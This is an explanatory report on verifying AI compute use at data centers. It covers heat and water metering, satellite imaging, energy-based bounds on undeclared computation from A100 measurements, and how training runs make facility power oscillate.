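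Operators can also use the heat from servers to warm buildings, as *Maximizing waste heat recovery from a building-integrated edge data center* describes. If the pipe to those buildings branches off before the verifier's sensors, the verifier will measure less heat than the site releases. The verifier would then need a heat meter on each branch.

Cooling towers remove heat mainly by evaporating water, so a site's water use provides another check on how much heat it produces. Evaporating a kilogram of water at typical tower temperatures takes about 2.4 million joules. If evaporation removed all the heat from a 100 MW load, it would use about 41 litres a second, or 3.6 million litres a day. A water utility might have a record of that consumption, independent of the electricity meter.

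But converting water use into heat is imprecise. Some of the heat warms the passing air instead of evaporating water, and that share is larger in cold weather. Operators also drain and replace part of the water to stop minerals from building up. A site that takes in 46 litres a second could therefore have a load of 75 MW or 150 MW. The load is 75 MW if the site drains one litre for every two that evaporate and evaporation removes all the heat. It is 150 MW if the site drains almost nothing and a quarter of the heat warms the air. A verifier could narrow this range by metering the drained water and recording the weather. At a site with sealed loops and dry coolers, water use gives almost no information about heat, because the cooling system consumes very little water.

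Weather affects the temperature readings too. Jadhav and Liu model the water leaving Frontier's towers as 4°C above the wet-bulb temperature, which is the lowest temperature that evaporating water can cool air to. On a humid day the whole loop runs warmer, even if the computers do the same work. On a single thermometer, this would look like a change in load. Taking the difference between two thermometers, one on each side of the equipment, would mostly cancel out the effect.

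### Why heat does not show the training cadence

The once-a-second swing in a training run's power is far too fast for a cooling system to follow, because metal, coolant and pipes all take time to warm up and cool down. In a simple model, a system with a response time of τ seconds multiplies a regular swing of frequency f by

1 / √(1 + (2πfτ)²)

The response time is the time the temperature takes to complete about 63% of its change after a sudden change in power. For a response time of 60 seconds and one swing a second, the square root is about 377, so the swing shrinks by that factor. If a 100 MW site's power swung by 20 MW, the heat reaching the sensor would vary by only about 53 kW. With a normal temperature rise of 10 K, the temperature would vary by about 0.005 K, a twentieth of the 0.1 K error in the earlier example.

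Slower changes survive much better:

| Time for one full rise and fall | Share of the swing left after a 60-second response |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.3% |
| 1 minute | 16% |
| 10 minutes | 85% |
| 1 hour | 99% |

Sixty seconds is illustrative, and real systems may be slower. Jadhav and Liu give the response times of supercomputer cooling loops in minutes. With a five-minute response time, a once-a-second swing would shrink almost 1,900-fold. Designers of cooling models do not track such fast changes either. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale*, Brewer, Wojda and colleagues (2024) simulated Frontier's power every second but updated the cooling model only every 15 seconds.

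Reading the thermometer more often would not help, because most of the swing has gone before the water reaches the thermometer. Water from different racks also travels different distances. At two metres a second, an extra ten metres of pipe delays the water by five seconds, or about five training steps, so the small ripples that remain largely cancel out when the streams mix.

Heat measurements can show when a large job starts or stops, and whether a site's load follows a daily rhythm. A load that stays flat for weeks might suggest training, but inference that does not depend on when users are awake could also keep the chips busy. An electricity meter that records every 15 minutes would give the same clue. No published study appears to have classified AI work from cooling data.

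### What satellites can measure

A verifier without access to a site could image its heat from above. Wasil and colleagues considered infrared imaging promising for finding concealed data centers, but did not test it. The British company SatVu now sells thermal satellite images in which each pixel is 3.5 metres wide on the ground. SatVu (2025) published an image of a large bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas, and said it showed which parts of the site were active and which were dormant, but did not estimate the site's power. The company described the image as "near-real-time", but according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the satellite probably took it in 2023, before failing that December.

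SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that the heat signatures of chillers and substations shift with workload, but it is a sales page and offers no data. A second satellite, HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, which should make the claim easier to test. The Federation of American Scientists leaves thermal imaging to future research.

Even a sharp thermal image is hard to convert into megawatts. The camera measures infrared radiation from surfaces, while most of a data center's heat leaves in moving air or water vapour. Suppose a site has 10,000 square metres of cooling equipment whose surface is 10 K warmer than its surroundings. At ordinary outdoor temperatures, the extra warmth would add only about 0.6 MW of radiation, even if the equipment was removing 100 MW of heat. Sun, wind and surface material can also change the temperature of a roof. A thermal image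 is therefore better evidence that equipment is running than of how much heat it removes. A bitcoin mine and an AI data center could also look much the same in a thermal image.

Visible images have a longer record of use, but they show equipment instead of heat. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and fans at a site and measures their size. It then uses a statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. The conversion to power is

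IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 MW by a standard industry conversion. That conversion assumes the towers cool the water by about 5.6 K, so the match confirms their rated capacity but doesn't show how much heat they actually remove.

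Epoch AI says product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate from Epoch AI's model, depending on how the operator runs the unit. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range probably understates the model's error, because Epoch AI had tuned the model using the same reference data.

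Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The model also does not cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

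The Federation of American Scientists used the first Colossus site, which has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, as a case study. Epoch AI's method gave a range of about 200–500 MW, compared with a published expected capacity of 300 MW. The Federation warns that such figures approximate capacity and do not measure the energy a site uses, partly because an image of a cooling tower does not show how fast its fans are turning.

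The Frontier supercomputer's heat output varied between 8 and 28 MW with its workload, while the installed equipment stayed the same. Its cooling system has four parallel branches, but one stays in reserve, so counting all four would overstate the capacity in normal use by about a third if the branches were equal. Visible-light images can therefore help a verifier estimate the most computing a site could support, but not how much it did in a given month.

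If a site burns its own fuel, its exhaust gases can provide remote evidence that it is operating. The nitrogen oxide study measured emissions from Colossus 2's gas plant with TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument that covers the contiguous United States every hour. Each pixel covers about 2 by 4.5 km, so emissions from nearby sources can blend together. To estimate electricity generation from the emissions, a verifier would also need to know how much nitrogen oxide the turbines release per unit of energy, which depends on their design and pollution controls.

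## How much undeclared computation could an energy reading fail to rule out?

Heat measurements can confirm how many joules a site used, but the same total is consistent with many different amounts of computation. An A100 doing 16-bit arithmetic uses between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation, depending mainly on the numbers it multiplies. If it spent 1,000 joules on this arithmetic, it could have performed anywhere from 457 trillion to 909 trillion operations. If the operator declared 457 trillion, the verifier could not rule out another 452 trillion.

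In their study of A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues express this uncertainty as a number, β, which is the most undeclared computation consistent with an energy reading, divided by the computation the machine could do in the same period at its peak rate. If β is 0.1, undeclared work equal to a tenth of the machine's capacity could have run without raising the reading above what the declared work alone might have used. Only a high reading suggests undeclared work, because extra work always adds energy.

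The calculation assumes a perfect meter. A real meter makes random errors, but these average out over a long recording. The uncertainty in energy per operation does not, because the declared work may use the same unknown amount of energy per operation, somewhere within the possible range, throughout the recording. A longer recording therefore leaves β unchanged. More frequent readings don't help either, because this model lets the energy per operation vary freely from moment to moment. Kimpson and colleagues expect that a verifier who modelled how quickly a real chip can change its power could learn more from a detailed recording, but they leave that to later work.

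The calculation also assumes that the declared work really ran. A power meter cannot confirm this, because another job could have used the same energy.

### The energy budget

The metered energy has three parts:

E = r_dec × C_dec + r_hid × C_hid + E₀

C_dec is the number of declared operations, and C_hid is the number of undeclared ones. On average, each declared operation uses r_dec joules and each undeclared one uses r_hid joules. E₀ is the overhead, the energy the machine would use without doing any of this arithmetic.

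The verifier measures E and takes C_dec from the declaration, but knows the other quantities only within ranges. Let r_high and r_low be the highest and lowest plausible values of r_dec. Honest work could have used as much as r_high × C_dec plus the highest plausible overhead, so the verifier has no grounds for suspicion until the reading exceeds that ceiling. The space beneath the ceiling is greatest if the declared work and the overhead actually used as little energy as they could. Undeclared work could fill that space, up to

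C_hid = [(r_high − r_low) × C_dec + ΔE₀] / r_min

where ΔE₀ is the width of the range for the overhead and r_min is the least energy an undeclared operation could use.

Dividing both sides by C_max, the number of operations the machine could perform at its peak rate, turns this into a share of the machine's capacity. The declared utilisation h is C_dec / C_max. The energy limit on β is then a straight line:

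s × h + b, with s = (r_high − r_low) / r_min and b = ΔE₀ / (r_min × C_max)

The slope s is the number of undeclared operations that would fit within the energy uncertainty of one declared operation. The constant b is the undeclared work that would fit within the uncertainty in the overhead. Energy uncertainty grows with declared work, so the upper limit on undeclared work rises with h.

### The time left on the machine

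Undeclared work also needs time on the chip. At the peak rate, the declared work takes up at least a share h of the period and leaves at most 1 − h. The number of extra operations that fit into the remaining time depends on their number format, because chips process narrower formats faster. Let γ be the peak rate in the undeclared work's format divided by the peak rate in the declared format. The second limit is then (1 − h) × γ. Both limits apply, so the smaller one sets the bound:

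β(h) = min[s × h + b, (1 − h) × γ]

The first limit rises with h and the second falls, so β is largest where they meet:

h = (γ − b) / (s + γ), where β = γ × (s + b) / (s + γ)

β equals b on a machine with no declared work, provided b is smaller than γ. It is zero when the declared work requires the machine to run at the peak rate the whole time.

### The result for one A100

Kimpson and colleagues measured most of the inputs on an A100 and took γ from Nvidia's published peak rates. They considered declared work in a 16-bit format, which the verifier has checked, and undeclared work in an 8-bit integer format.

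*Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) found that the power an A100 drew for the same matrix calculation varied by up to 67% with the values in the matrices. This independent result supports a range roughly as wide as 1.10 to 2.19 pJ for declared work. Without a check on the format, the 25-fold range across all formats would apply, and the energy reading would rule out very little undeclared computation.

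The estimate of undeclared work depends on how much energy each extra operation adds. Dividing a chip's total energy by its total operations would overstate this figure, because the total includes baseline energy that the chip would have used anyway. The researchers therefore measured energy use over a series of ten-second periods. In each period, the chip ran the same block of 16-bit work and a different number of extra matrix multiplications, and idled for the rest. Total energy rose linearly with the number of extra operations, and the slope gave the 0.53 pJ per 8-bit operation mentioned earlier. They used 0.51 pJ, the lower end of the statistical uncertainty, so that the bound on undeclared computation would err on the high side.

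The range for the overhead comes from measurements of the chip's power in five idle conditions, from a cold chip with no program loaded to one that had just finished a heavy job. The readings ran from 62.9 to 96.2 W. After the top reading, the chip's power fell to 76.5 W over the next four measurements, but the range includes the top reading because a verifier would not know which idle condition applied. Allowing for a 5% meter error in both directions widens the range to 59.8–101.0 W, a span of 41.2 W.

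The A100's peak is 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format and 624 trillion in the 8-bit integer format. The inputs are therefore:

- s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.14
- b = 41.2 W / (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) ≈ 0.26
- γ = 624 / 312 = 2

They give a worst case of β = 1.16, at a declared utilisation of 42%.

Working in watts gives the same result. At 42% utilisation, the chip performs about 131 trillion declared operations a second, which could take 144 to 287 W. The uncertainty is therefore 143 W, or 184 W with the overhead. At 0.51 pJ per operation, 184 W is enough for about 361 trillion undeclared operations a second, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit peak.

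The bound exceeds one machine because C_max counts the operations the chip could perform in the declared 16-bit format, while the undeclared operations are in an 8-bit format that runs twice as fast. The declared work leaves 58% of the time free, which at twice the rate is enough for 1.16 machines' worth of operations. This counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, although it is less precise.

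A declared utilisation of 42% is also realistic, since Meta's Llama 3 run reached 41% on H100s. If newer chips behave like the A100, ordinary large training runs would fall close to the utilisation at which an energy reading is least able to rule out undeclared work.

The bound is somewhat pessimistic because it uses published peak rates. In the researchers' tests, the A100 reached 247 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format and 308 trillion in the 8-bit format, so the 8-bit format was only 25% faster. Using these measured rates lowers the worst case to 0.91. In a direct test on another A100, runs with undeclared work of up to 0.41 of the machine's capacity passed the energy check, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

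If the verifier could assume that the undeclared work also used a 16-bit format, the bound would fall to 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for a hidden attempt to train a frontier model, because they do not think 8-bit integer training is a viable way to reach that capability. But *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 1.6-billion-parameter model from scratch at 8-bit integer precision on 400 billion tokens. The model's loss gradually diverged from that of a 16-bit version, and the model is far smaller than a frontier one, so the result does not refute the assumption, but it does make the assumption risky for an agreement that has to last for years. Newer chips weaken the assumption further, because they support the 8-bit floating-point formats that Epoch AI believes most of the largest runs already use.

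### What could narrow the bound

Kimpson and colleagues then calculate how far extra information or assumptions would lower the worst case. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Added condition | Input that changes | Worst-case β |
|---|---|---|
| Meter reading and checked number format only | none | 1.16 |
| Verifier re-runs the declared work, with the operator's clock observed | uncertainty per declared operation falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
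| Undeclared work resembles the measured transformer blocks | least energy per undeclared operation rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm, with its data loaded, throughout | overhead range narrows from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 |

The figure falls nearly twentyfold, from 1.16 to 0.059, but the verifier makes a new measurement only in the re-run. The last two conditions are assumptions about what the operator's chips were doing.

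### Re-running the declared work

A verifier can re-run declared work on its own computers to confirm that the work produced the declared results, which is the purpose of re-running in Baker and colleagues' scheme. Re-running can also show how much energy the work takes.

The operator would have to hand over enough detail for someone else to repeat the job. Scher and Thiergart propose repeating it in a data center that both sides trust, which would ideally report only whether the results match. Both sides would need to believe that the data center could not leak the operator's models or code, which Scher and Thiergart think may take new hardware or very strict security.

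Even an honest re-run of a job may not match the original exactly. Computers round the result of nearly every floating-point operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and different chips and software add in different orders. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that inference usually gives bit-for-bit identical results if the verifier knows the chip model, the software, the model's number format, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests were processed together. The exceptions were some models compressed to integer formats, whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces the rounding of four Nvidia chips, including the A100 and H100.

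For training, Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every addition in advance, so an auditor can repeat any step of their run on one machine, even a consumer GPU or an ordinary processor, and check that the result is identical. On the 48 H100s they used, their method was about five times slower than standard training software and reached about 5% of the chips' peak rate. A developer of frontier models would be unlikely to accept that slowdown for a whole run.

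Such methods greatly strengthen the assumption that the declared work ran, but an exact match does not rule out other work. It also does not necessarily provide an energy figure. Cankaya's program can confirm an A100's output without an A100, but to learn the job's energy use, a verifier has to run it on the same kind of chip and meter it.

With that measurement, the verifier only has to allow for the difference between its own chips and the operator's, rather than the full range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. Kimpson and colleagues assume this difference is 0.05 pJ per operation, which lowers the worst case to 0.34. The assumption draws on the 2–3% agreement they found among A100s, but they did not measure the gap between different chip models, firmware or cooling systems. If the difference were 0.2 pJ, which they suggest for chips from different manufacturers, the worst case would be 0.54. Even if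 the chips matched perfectly, the worst case would still be 0.26, because re-running the work does not reduce the uncertainty in the overhead.

### The clock speed problem

The figure of 0.34 depends on the verifier knowing the clock speed of the operator's chips. If the verifier measures a job at one clock speed and the operator runs it at another, the voltage may differ too. That could change the energy per operation by the factor of about 1.5 mentioned earlier, far more than the few per cent that Kimpson and colleagues allow for differences between chips. The worst case would then stay at about 1, and re-running the work would barely improve on checking the number format. The two lower figures in the table, 0.071 and 0.059, also depend on knowing the clock speed. The verifier would also need to know where the chip kept its data, though that made little difference in the matrix multiplications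 that Kimpson and colleagues tested.

No deployable method yet lets a verifier observe the clock. Kimpson and colleagues mention three possibilities.

The chip could report its own clock speed in a form that the operator cannot alter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of proposed mechanisms, concludes that secure reporting of a chip's activity still needs research and development before regulators or treaty inspectors could rely on it. The review considers the security features of Nvidia's H100 the most relevant available, but notes that current versions do not cover jobs that run on several GPUs, which include every large training run.

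The data center could instead lock all its chips at one agreed clock speed. The verifier would then need proof that the lock stayed in place, because the operator controls the software that sets that speed.

An antenna near the rack might also pick up the clock, since a circuit that switches at a given frequency emits radio waves at that frequency. *Kraken* (2026) describes radio measurements taken 25 and 100 cm from a consumer GPU, an Nvidia RTX 4090. The signal was much stronger at the memory's frequency than at the core clock's, and a rack holds many chips close together, so isolating one chip's clock could be difficult. *Kraken* also studies how to extract a neural network's parameters from such emissions, so an operator could reasonably object to the antenna as a spying device.

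### Assumptions about hidden work and idle power

The largest proportional drop in the table, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that undeclared work uses at least 2.53 pJ per operation instead of 0.51 pJ. The 0.51 pJ figure comes from a chip multiplying zeros, which produces nothing of value. The 8-bit Pythia layer described earlier used at least 2.53 pJ for each additional operation. Under this assumption, the same unexplained energy is enough for only about a fifth as many operations.

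Kimpson and colleagues measured only two configurations of that layer, and they do not claim that all useful computation needs 2.53 pJ. The layer ran inference, so they have no equivalent measurement for training. To rely on 0.071, a verifier would have to show that the undeclared work of concern could not use much less energy per operation on the chip in question. Meter readings cannot show this, because the verifier does not know the format or content of undeclared work.

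The final condition concerns the overhead, whose range has a lower end set by a cold chip with no program loaded. A chip that has been working throughout the period, with its data in memory, cannot be in that state. Leaving out the readings from unprepared chips raises the lower end from 59.8 to 69.7 W and narrows the range to 31.3 W, which lowers β from 0.071 to 0.059. Without the earlier conditions, this one would lower the original bound only from 1.16 to 1.12, because most of the uncertainty there comes from the energy used by the declared work.

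Once the other uncertainties have shrunk, overhead contributes the most, about 0.040 of the final bound of 0.059. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that a trusted on-site measurement of the overhead would leave an uncertainty of about 8.5 W and lower the bound to 0.030. The measurement would have to separate the chip's baseline power from its arithmetic power while a job is running, which an ordinary meter on the supply cable cannot do.

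### From one chip to a data center

All the measured figures come from A100 chips in one computing cluster, running one version of Nvidia's driver. The formula applies to other chips, but its inputs have to be measured again. The researchers could not vary the clock speed. An operator who can would widen the range for declared work and might also lower the energy of an undeclared operation, so even 1.16 may be too low for a real agreement.

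In another respect, the figure may be too high, because the formula assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the undeclared work all used the least energy possible during the same period. Kimpson and colleagues do not know whether a chip can minimize all three at once. If it cannot, β overstates how much undeclared work could really run. The 1.16 figure is therefore cautious for a verifier's purposes, but it is weak evidence that an operator could hide that much work.

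Kimpson and colleagues took their energy readings from the chip's own counter rather than an outside meter. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) compared the built-in power readings of Nvidia GPUs with those of an external meter, as part of tests on more than 70 GPUs. On the A100 and H100, the built-in sensor sampled the power only 25% of the time. For a program that ran for about a third of a second on an A100, the sensor gave readings from 80 to 200 W, depending on which moments it sampled. Nvidia does not document whether the energy counter has the same gaps. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the risk by keeping the chip steadily busy for about 1.5 seconds in each test of energy per operation, and their 5% allowance matches the error that Yang and colleagues found in the power readings. Tests with an outside meter would still be needed, because a verifier would use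 one.

An outside meter adds uncertainty because it also measures other equipment. Of the 1.4 kW of IT power assumed earlier for each H100, about 700 W goes to equipment other than the GPU. A 6% error in estimating that 700 W would be as large as the A100's entire overhead range.

Kimpson and colleagues offer no version of the formula for a whole facility, where the operator decides how to spread declared work across chips and number formats. The position of the meter would affect the bound. Suppose that 42 of 100 identical A100s run declared work at their peak rate and the other 58 have none. With a meter on each chip, the busy chips have no time for undeclared work and the idle ones each have a bound of 0.26, so the average across all 100 is 0.15. With one meter for all 100, the uncertainty in the busy chips' energy could also hide work on the idle ones, and the bound returns to 1.16.

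Even a small β can represent a lot of computation at a large site. At their peak 16-bit rate, the H100s in the earlier 100 MW example could perform about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Nobody has shown that the lowest A100 figure, 0.059, also applies to H100s, but if it does, an energy reading could miss 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the threshold in the EU's AI Act. With a β of 0.41, it could miss 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

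These margins matter most for agreements that permit training below a certain size. Kimpson and colleagues note in their facility study that a regular pattern in the power draw could reveal a training run without showing whether it was small enough to be permitted. The verifier would have to use the energy total to estimate the run's size. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the reading were inconclusive, the verifier could ask for clarification, investigate the site more closely, or demand that the site temporarily pause its work.

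## Why does a large training run make a data center's power rise and fall?

Second-to-second changes in power may show whether undeclared work was a training run, which an energy total cannot. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes GPUs drawing close to their rated maximum power while they compute and sometimes close to their idle power while they exchange gradients with each other. Vercellino and colleagues measured about 72.5 W on idle H100 GPUs and 696 W in a stress test.

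### Why the swings add up

GPUs usually exchange gradients through an all-reduce, which combines the gradients from every GPU and returns the same result to each. No GPU can begin the next training step without that result, so thousands of GPUs stay synchronized.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta site with about 83,000 GB200 GPUs in five buildings. When one training job occupies most of the GPUs, their power fluctuations add up to large swings for the whole site. The peaks on different GPUs and racks still occur milliseconds apart, but this hardly affects slow swings. If the offsets followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds, a combined 1 Hz swing would lose less than 0.1% of its height, while a 50 Hz ripple would lose about 70%.

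Vercellino and colleagues provide some laboratory support for this. They adapted Llama-2 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to a new task on 2, 4, 8 and 16 servers with four H100s each, and measured the power ten times a second. The standard deviation of the total power grew in proportion to the number of servers, as expected for synchronised loads, rather than to its square root, as expected for independent ones. The largest test used only 64 GPUs, and the readings came from the chips' own sensors.

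The swing is a smaller percentage of the power measured at the building's meter, because the meter also covers equipment with steadier power. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H100's power can fall by 80% within milliseconds, and gives the example of a job on 50,000 GPUs that drops from 35 MW to 7 MW. That example counts only the GPUs, at 700 W each. With the earlier assumptions of 1.4 kW of IT power per H100 and a PUE of 1.2, the whole building would draw 84 MW. If only the GPUs' power changed, the building's power would fall by 28 MW, or a third.

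The drop is also less abrupt at the meter than at the servers. In *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, a review of 160 documents, Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026) note that a server's power supply holds its input current for one or two cycles of the alternating current. A whole facility therefore takes roughly 50 milliseconds to change its power, which is still short compared with a one-second training step.

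Developers can make the dips smaller by sending some gradients while the chips are still computing. But most training jobs still have a significant synchronisation phase at the end of each step, according to Choukse and colleagues. Asynchronous training, in which GPUs do not wait for one another, avoids the problem, but it can make the model less accurate or slow its learning.

### How long one cycle lasts

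The length of a training step depends on how much arithmetic it contains and how fast the cluster works. With the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, a step takes about

T = 6 × N × B / (M × F × u)

seconds. N is the number of parameters, B the number of tokens in one step, M the number of chips, F the peak rate of each chip and u its utilisation. Because utilisation is an average over the whole step, T includes the time spent waiting.

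Suppose 16,000 H100s at 40% utilisation train a model with 405 billion parameters. A step of four million tokens takes about 1.5 seconds, so steps repeat at about 0.65 Hz. A step of 16 million tokens takes about six seconds, which lowers the rate to 0.16 Hz. Doubling the number of chips would halve these times if batch size and utilisation stayed the same. "About once a second" is therefore a typical figure for the models of training power discussed here, but an ordinary choice of batch size can make a run's rate very different.

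Choukse and colleagues give a similarly wide range, from drops once a second or faster to drops every few tens of seconds.

### Swings measured in working data centers

Choukse and colleagues published a power trace from a large training job on racks of H100 servers. Most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or cycles lasting from five seconds down to a third of a second. Jensen and colleagues, who seem to have used the same trace to test their equipment, found that its deepest dips came about every 22 seconds (0.045 Hz), so one job can make power fluctuate at several frequencies at once. Choukse and colleagues also state that the power of a single data center can swing by tens of megawatts. Their trace cannot confirm that figure, because Vercellino and colleagues point out that a power profile published jointly by large computing companies, apparently this one, is normalised and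 covers only a few minutes.

Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, distinguish three typical shapes in training loads:

- High power with brief dips, when the GPUs wait for data to synchronise.
- Bursts of computation separated by short idle periods.
- A nearly square wave, which in their example alternates between 50% and 100% of the rated load once a second.

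Some reports describe loads that swing between 10% and 100%. In some runs, power also fluctuates faster, at 5 to 30 Hz, during the high-power part of each slow cycle.

The longest published record comes from Dominion Energy, an electric utility in Virginia. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) investigated power swings at a substation that supplies a data center in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*. Data collected over a longer period suggested that the swings came from a load switching regularly between high and low power. They had first looked like grid instability because Dominion noticed them after a nearby power line went out of service. Cheerla and Yogarathnam give the length of the record as about a year and the frequency of the swings as about 0.40 Hz, or one cycle every 2.5 seconds.

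This is good evidence that a data center's work can leave a regular pattern on the grid side of its supply, but weaker evidence about training, because Cheerla and Yogarathnam discuss the case alongside AI training and attribute it to the workload without identifying the job. They also warn that a recorder at the grid connection cannot always show why power changed, since a reduction in computing and a switch to backup power can look the same.

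Dominion used synchrophasor units, which utilities install across a network to take precisely timed measurements, typically 30 or 60 times a second. According to the North American SynchroPhasor Initiative (NASPI), utilities already use them widely to detect oscillations of about 0.1–2 Hz, a band that covers most of the expected range of training cadences. So part of the equipment needed to observe a large run from outside the data center already exists, although the utility controls it.

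The operator's records may be much coarser. At the Meta site, each rack's power supply averages its readings over one second, which removes a 1 Hz swing, and the monitoring system logs the result only every few seconds. Ardestani and colleagues found the site's power monitoring too slow to trigger countermeasures against the swings.

Utilities study these patterns because repeated swings can resonate with generators and long transmission lines. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, a utility in the southeastern United States, limits fluctuations at a large customer's connection to 10 MW between 0.1 and 5 Hz, measured in bands 0.1 Hz wide. The 28 MW drop in the earlier example would probably exceed that limit if it recurred every second. Operators therefore have a reason to install batteries or otherwise smooth the load.

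### Start-up, checkpoints, faults and the end of a run

Slower changes in power come before and after the regular cycles, and also interrupt them. Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* illustrates a job in which power rises rapidly, swings sharply many times over a long period, and falls rapidly when all the GPUs become idle together. The initial rise can be slower. In Vercellino and colleagues' tests with Llama-2, it took about three minutes, while the servers loaded the model and data and divided the work among the GPUs.

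Training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state, so that a failure does not destroy weeks of work. The GPUs may do little arithmetic until the copy is complete. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) reports GPU power during a real pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset. Power was steady during training and dropped quickly whenever the system saved a checkpoint. The steady power does not necessarily conflict with the swings in the trace from Choukse and colleagues, because infrequent readings would hide a once-a-second cycle, and a run that overlaps computation with communication would have smaller dips.

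Faults are less regular. If a GPU or network link fails, the rest of the job may have to stop and restart from the last checkpoint. Jensen and colleagues describe sudden, often unpredictable drops in power every few minutes from checkpoints, restarts, faults and stalled communication. A slow GPU has a subtler effect. At the Meta site, limiting one GPU's power can delay the whole job, so the other GPUs spend more time waiting and their average power falls too.

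Some training runs also pause to test the model. Vercellino and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on 16 servers and measured combined power ranging from about 12 to 48 kW. Power varied most during evaluation, when the unfinished model generated images. Generating images is inference, so a training job can include periods when its power use does not look like training, even if the operator is not trying to disguise it.

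These events can help a verifier recognise a long training run, but none of them is unique to training. Climate models and other large scientific programs also start on many machines together and save checkpoints.

### The Ko and Zhu model of a training run

Companies rarely publish power data from whole facilities, so researchers often use synthetic data. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) introduced a model of the power used in training to study its effects on electricity grids. Kimpson and colleagues later used this model in their simulated facility meter, so their detection results depend on how realistic the model is.

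The model alternates between a high-power computing phase and a low-power synchronising phase. Cycle number i lasts

T(i) = 1 / [f₀ × (1 + ξ(i))]

seconds. The basic cadence f₀ stays fixed for each run, while ξ is a random variation, drawn afresh for every cycle, with a standard deviation of 10%. The model also varies the share of each cycle spent computing, and adds noise to the power in both phases. Ko and Zhu use the same structure for fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a narrower task, but with different values:

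| Property | Training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence | 0.5–1.5 Hz | 0.3–0.7 Hz |
| Share of the cycle at high power | 55–80% | 70–90% |
| Average drop in the low-power phase | 30% | 80% |

Consider a training job that draws 100 MW while computing, at a cadence of 1 Hz and with 67.5% of each cycle at high power. Without the random variation, it draws 100 MW for 0.675 seconds and 70 MW for 0.325 seconds, an average of about 90 MW. Krajacic and colleagues give the standard formula for the regular waves that make up such a pattern:

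A(h) = [4 × P_f / (h × π)] × |sin(h × π × D)|

A(h) is the height, measured from the average, of the wave at h times the cadence. P_f is half the total swing, and D is the share of the cycle spent at high power. With P_f at 15 MW, the wave at 1 Hz is about 16 MW high, the one at 2 Hz about 8.5 MW, and the one at 3 Hz only 0.5 MW. This job's frequency spectrum would therefore have a main peak at the cadence and a smaller one at twice the cadence.

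Ko and Zhu based their model's values on published measurements and on reports that link data centers to oscillations near 1 Hz. They had no access to recordings from a large training facility. They judged that the model's output resembled a trace published by Google Cloud and measurements of GPU power, and that its timing fit rack measurements, although the main frequencies differed. Researchers at Amazon Web Services and Meta reviewed the results and found them consistent with their own experience.

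These qualitative checks make the general shape plausible, but they do not show how often the model's cadence, depth and noise match those of real runs. The 30% drop looks small beside the 80% reported for an H100, although it is close to the one-third drop calculated above for the whole building. Ko and Zhu also assume that one large training job uses 90% of a site's AI power and that small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest, which they call an educated estimate. Cheerla and Yogarathnam found that almost all simulations of such oscillations have the same weakness, because they use load patterns that are synthetic or derived from computing records rather than measured at a facility.

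### Why the cadence drifts

The random variation in Ko and Zhu's formula makes individual cycles longer or shorter but leaves the average cadence unchanged, so it widens the peak in the spectrum. Kimpson and colleagues calculate the width as roughly 2π × σ² × f₀, where σ is the standard deviation of ξ. With σ at 0.1 and a cadence of 1 Hz, the peak is about 0.06 Hz wide, almost 20 times the frequency resolution of a five-minute recording.

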